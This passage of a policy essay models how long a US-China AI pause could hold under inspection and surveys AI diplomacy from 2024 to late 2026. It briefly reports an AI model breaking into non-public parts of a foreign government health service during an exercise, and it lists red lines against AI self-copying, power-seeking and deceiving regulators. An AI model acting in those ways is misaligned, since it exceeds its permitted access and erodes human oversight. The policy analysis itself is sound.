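If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get a payoff of 1.0. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, cheating has an average payoff of about 2.5, the same as complying. So inspectors need at least a 32% chance of discovering a breakout within the window, and as the window shrinks, they have to work faster to maintain that chance.

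Faster discovery costs more, but keeping the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys a discovery rate of 0.056 a month, so inspectors would take 18 months on average to discover a breakout. That rate is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 6.89 months. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9 of the pause, and after that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than 1.5.

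| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discovery rate needed (per month) | Can the countries afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 18.9 | 6.89 | 0.056 | Only just |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement would last longer if the follower matched the leader's safety research and inspectors could confirm it. Gan illustrates this by lowering the assumed risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. That makes compliance more valuable and cheating less tempting, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and the agreement holds until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring has a larger effect, reducing the window needed to 3.45 months and extending the agreement until at least month 31.8. After that, the 36-month pause would end before a secret project could catch up, so the model no longer applies.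 If monitoring cost twice as much, it would be too expensive for an agreement to work even at the start.

Delays in responding also shorten the time an agreement would hold. If the leader needs a month to restart after discovering a breakout, the agreement holds only until month 14.8, or month 10.9 if it needs two. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan complained that it had a lot of detail about making compute visible but almost none about how the two countries would make decisions. Spending two months arguing over an ambiguous discovery could matter as much as a weakness in the inspections.

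Gan's standard is also fairly low. Even if a 32% chance of discovery deters most cheating, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping discovery. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times the rate the countries are willing to pay for.

### What the model leaves uncertain

Gan assumes these inputs. He takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and he chooses the values and the cost of monitoring himself. The exact numbers of months are therefore only illustrative. The idea that growing compute shortens the window is more robust, since it holds in every variation he tries in which the window starts above zero.

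The results change most if the follower does more of its own research. In the main example, the follower does only as much research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. If China had a tenth of America's compute and used it equally well, Gan's other examples suggest the agreement would fail between month 2.5 and month 8. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and an agreement could not start unless monitoring became cheaper.

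Gan also fixes the follower's time to respond to American cheating at 12 months. If that time shrank as compute grew, and a secret project needed 12 months' worth of normal progress to become decisive, the agreement would last until month 12.4. But being overtaken may not be decisive. In his main example, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be first to build AI better than the top human experts, so the follower gains only if its temporary lead is useful in itself.

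Greater danger doesn't always make the agreement last longer. In one of Gan's scenarios, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that caught its rival cheating would be better off waiting than racing, so its threat to restart the race would not be believable. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

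### Could a pause last five years?

Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months, from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's main example, the agreement would fail less than a third of the way through. Under his equations, a 60-month pause would last until roughly month 37 with cheaper monitoring, and until roughly month 42 with matched safety research as well.

Plan A could make the problem harder by helping other countries catch up before the pause. If the two countries are equal, either can take the lead as soon as it cheats, so whether an agreement holds depends on how large a secret lead must be to be decisive. If six months of normal progress is enough, Gan finds that no agreement works at his assumed cost of monitoring. If it takes 18 months of progress, the agreement lasts until month 22.8.

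But Gan assumes a cheating country would use its whole research programme, while Plan A's inspectors would leave a secret project with about 1.5% of the chips. Under his rule for converting compute into research, that project would work at about 12% of full speed. If it could not add chips, it would need almost 12 years to match the first 12 months of progress by an open, growing programme. This fits the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade. A five-year pause therefore looks possible if inspectors can find nearly all the chips, keep track of new ones and confirm what the declared ones are doing. If they can count chips but not tell what they are computing, a country could cheat inside its declared data centres, and Gan's shorter windows would apply.

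A country could also break out openly by expelling the inspectors and taking over its declared data centres. Its rival would know at once, but if this happened after five years of compute growth at Gan's assumed rate, the two countries would resume the race with about a thousand times as much compute as when they stopped. This is why Plan A lets each country destroy the other's new data centres. Davidson's alternative, limiting new data centres from the start, would make Gan's window shrink more slowly, or not at all if compute stopped growing.

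### Preparing before a deal

Five years of serious work starting at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2031, about two years after Plan A's deal. Governments that needed an agreement sooner would have to use cruder methods. The simplest is to switch chips off so they can't be used for training, but hospitals and businesses would also lose the AI they had come to depend on. Limits on the connections between chips would do less damage and could be ready fairly soon.

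Much of the preparation does not require China's consent. IFP, an American policy institute, wants CAISI and industry to lead a consortium that builds and tests verification equipment. The consortium would set up test sites for government, companies and nonprofits, and run prize competitions funded by philanthropists. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments start tracking AI chips and the machines that make them, and allow academics in rival countries to discuss verification. Scher and Thiergart would start developing tamper-proof devices and neutral data centres early, because these take years.

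Somebody also has to try to defeat the equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for an attacking team that controls the tests and publishes the results, including the failures. It cites Project Vela, an American programme that began researching ways to detect nuclear explosions in 1959, when nobody knew whether there would be a treaty to check. In October 1963, a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water came into force, and Vela's first satellites went up within days.

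America and China could begin by testing checks on a small cluster of old chips that held no secrets, perhaps as part of their official dialogue on AI. Experts from each country would take turns hiding a forbidden training run and looking for the other's. They would learn how long it takes to find a hidden run and how much it costs, two of the numbers Gan had to assume.

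## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had promised to talk about AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They had not agreed on any limit to how powerful AI may become or how fast companies may develop it.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials held the first talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House, the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither side promised anything, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

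Biden and Xi made further progress in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments' accounts of that meeting affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and call for prudence in developing military AI.

This was probably an easy promise to make, since neither leader wanted a machine to decide whether to start a nuclear war. It is also narrow, because an AI could still watch for incoming missiles, judge whether an alarm was real and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might follow its advice. The statement provides for no inspections or penalties. But both countries published the same commitment, which makes it harder for either to deny later.

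### Beijing, May 2026

Eighteen months later, during Trump's summit in Beijing, Bessent said that the two delegations were discussing "guardrails" for AI. They would also set up a protocol to stop criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026).

The Chinese foreign ministry was vaguer. It said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Its short statement mentions neither guardrails nor a protocol. A strict protocol would be awkward for China because its companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which anyone, including criminals, can download.

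No published text appears to support reports that the two countries have agreed on "minimum guardrails". The closest first-hand statements are Bessent's remarks in May and Trump's comment in November that he and Xi thought guardrails were good. Neither Bessent nor Trump listed any guardrails.

Each side also portrayed the other as negotiating from weakness. Bessent said Beijing was interested in guardrails because America was ahead. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. If leaders on both sides believed these claims, each would have expected the other to make the first concession.

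On 19 May, investingLive (2026) reported that consultations on guardrails would probably begin within four to eight weeks, but they took almost 18 weeks to begin.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). He said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. America kept its chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

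Beijing said much less about the meeting. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end of a report on trade. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

Trade officials had therefore taken over the subject from the diplomats and security officials who handled it in Geneva. This has some advantages, because Bessent and He meet often and have their presidents' backing, while the Geneva talks lapsed after one session. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt talks about AI accidents, and trade negotiators may know little about testing models.

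The two governments announced the results of the state visit separately, on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The countries "established" them | The countries agreed to establish them |
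| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

The first difference is only in the name. The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept the old one. The governments haven't settled on a name for the subject, so they will need some time to agree on how to define a dangerous model.

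The texts agree on substance, committing both countries to meet again and to set up an AI channel. Neither text requires a company to test a model, delay a release or report anything to its own government. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reports. That work could matter more than the AI channel if an incident looked like an attack.

Weeks before the summit, both governments had sounded hostile to limits on AI. Trump had called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Beijing had accused Amodei of fearmongering to help America. At the summit, Xi proposed that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". His wording covers people who use AI to do harm but not AI that does harm without being told to.

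### What would trigger a warning?

Some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). They may have settled some of this in private.

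A case from June 2026 shows how hard the threshold is to set. During an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, it is unclear whether Washington should have warned Beijing, because the harm was slight but an American AI had broken into a foreign government's computers.

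The threshold matters because once a channel works, either country can treat a missing warning as evidence that an attack was deliberate. Suppose AI agents on American servers break into a Chinese power company, and Beijing sees an even chance that America ordered the attack. Beijing expects Washington to send a warning after 90% of accidents, and to send a false one as cover in 30% of deliberate attacks. A warning would then lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate from 50% to 25%, while the lack of one would raise it to about 88%.

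So if an American official stayed quiet because the break-in seemed too minor to report, Beijing could become more suspicious than it would have been without a channel. EconoTimes cites a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article in which Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Warnings would be more convincing if they included facts a real attacker would want to hide, such as which servers the agents were using and how to shut them out.

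Washington and Moscow made a more specific agreement in 1971. They agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to give advance notice of certain missile launches. An equivalent rule for AI might require each country to warn the other whenever one of its AI systems entered a network in the other country without permission, or copied itself to computers its developer did not control.

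An AI channel also works only if both governments answer it, and nothing in the September texts requires them to. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though their ministries already had a telephone link. Beijing may treat an AI channel differently, since China would sometimes be the side that needed to explain an accident.

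### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The same day, Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said that America opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

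According to other reports, Trump rejected something narrower. Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation", and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) also takes him to mean global rules. If he objects only to rules from international bodies, he could still make a deal with Xi, but he has little to offer if he opposes all strong regulation. Either way, he also promised not to let anyone "control" AI, which sounds like a poor start to negotiations on a slowdown.

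Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he also called AI an engine of growth in his speech to the summit and encouraged other countries to use it to upgrade their industries. China's government likewise promotes both adoption and safety at home.

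Trump sounded more positive about AI safety after meeting Xi. He said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent reported the most concrete result, that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

Bessent gave two different versions of this agreement in the same interview. According to AsiaOne, he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would prohibit a ship's gun from firing at an incoming missile by itself. The second is much closer to what armed forces are likely to accept, but it would allow a general to order an invasion and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets.

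Even the word "involved" is vague. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour is involved, but has 18 seconds to consider each one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. Beijing does not appear to have published a matching text, so for now the pledge, unlike the nuclear statement of 2024, depends on Bessent's account.

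It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. China's public summary did not mention testing. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date for a separate round, and by 5 December neither appeared to have confirmed that one had happened. They may have counted the presidents' hour together as the dialogue. The American wording was "by November", so they could even argue that the September talks were enough.

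The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, at a summit of the G20 group of large economies. They will have to divide their time between AI and trade. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China can also raise its grievance over new American limits on renting chips abroad, which the US announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

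### What the scientists proposed

Scientists from the two countries have agreed on much more than their governments have. The best-known unofficial channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023 and had met three more times by July 2025. Its participants have included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, China's most honoured computer scientist. Xue Lan, who chaired a Chinese government committee of experts on AI governance, has also taken part.

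At the first meeting, they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five limits on what AI systems should do or be able to do:

- No AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- No AI should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction.
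- No AI should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own.
- No AI should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

The first of these would directly restrain a race because it covers AI that builds a more capable successor. It resembles the speed limits Amodei proposed in 2026. A company could still evade it by approving improvements without checking them. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists asked countries to prepare for AI emergencies together and to fund research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders could check.

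Companies have also used private channels. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023, before the two governments had held any talks of their own.

People in these meetings can explore an idea without committing their country to it. A scientist can say that a limit on AI self-improvement seems workable, and an official can later adopt the idea. But companies and governments do not have to follow the scientists' advice, and the scientists have little influence over secret military work. Their main achievement so far is to show that experts in both countries can agree on what to forbid. An agreement between them is harder to dismiss as one country's trick to slow the other down.

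### Pressure at home and from abroad

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, a step the summits have not taken, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use.

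Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, his priority for the next Congress. That ban is close to the scientists' first red line. Its chances improved when the Republicans lost control of Congress in November, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Sanders was still pressing for the full ban in early December, when he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech.

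Such a law would not bind Chinese companies, but like Kokotajlo's proposal to regulate American companies first, it could make an American offer to Beijing more credible. It would also give negotiators a definition of forbidden AI to start from.

Polls suggest that many American voters would accept slower progress. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. In a survey that year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, 64% said superhuman AI should wait until developers had proved it safe and controllable, or should never be built. Neither question included the condition most likely to change people's minds, which is that China would carry on developing AI.

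In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and people may hesitate to criticise a technology the government promotes. The result is also weak evidence of views on superintelligence, since someone who likes a translation app might still want a ban on AI that nobody can switch off. Public opinion could therefore put pressure on Washington, but there is little sign that it will push Beijing towards a limit.

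Other governments are also trying to shape an agreement. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

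The G20 includes both America and China, so the compact could let them accept the same rules without appearing to give in to each other. The compact's section on incidents could also fill the gaps in the September channel, for example by defining what countries must disclose. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions, and Trump had rejected global rules 11 days before Burnham spoke. Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law. If other governments also wait, none of them will have rules that the others can use as an example.

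### Talk without limits, or a start?

Sceptics can point out that two and a half years of diplomacy have not delayed any training runs. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. The governments have promised talks three times, in 2023, May 2026 and September 2026, and each promise has led to at most one known meeting. Talks can do harm if they let leaders look responsible while their companies speed up. After the May summit, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as "uncertain".

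Optimists see the meetings as groundwork. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the May summit had made dialogue on AI more pragmatic, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two countries need to talk regularly before something goes wrong. An official who already knows her counterpart can learn in minutes whether an alarming event was an accident. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, although he expects distrust to slow even these. China said in late September that it was willing to continue the dialogue (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

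The Cold War gives both groups some support. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. Both agreements came out of the same fear, but the hotline did not cause the ban, which the two countries had been negotiating since 1958. They didn't agree on the first limits on their long-range missiles until 1972, and both built thousands of warheads in the meantime. If Kokotajlo is right that AI has an even chance of fully automating its own research by the end of 2028, America and China have less time than the nine years between the hotline and those limits.

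None of the agreements so far restrains the development of AI. The nuclear statement and Bessent's military pledge at most restrict how armed forces use AI, and a country could honour both while racing to superintelligence. The incident channel might prevent a war that neither side wanted, which would make it worthwhile even if the race continued. The exchange of testing methods comes closest to a limit, because countries that test models the same way could later agree not to release any that fail. America's chip rules do slow Chinese developers, but Washington imposed them without Beijing's consent.

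The governments could soon show whether the optimists are right. With little effort and without giving away secrets, they could name the offices that run the channel, define a reportable incident and send a test warning. If they can't do that in the months after Miami, they are unlikely to agree on who may inspect a data centre.
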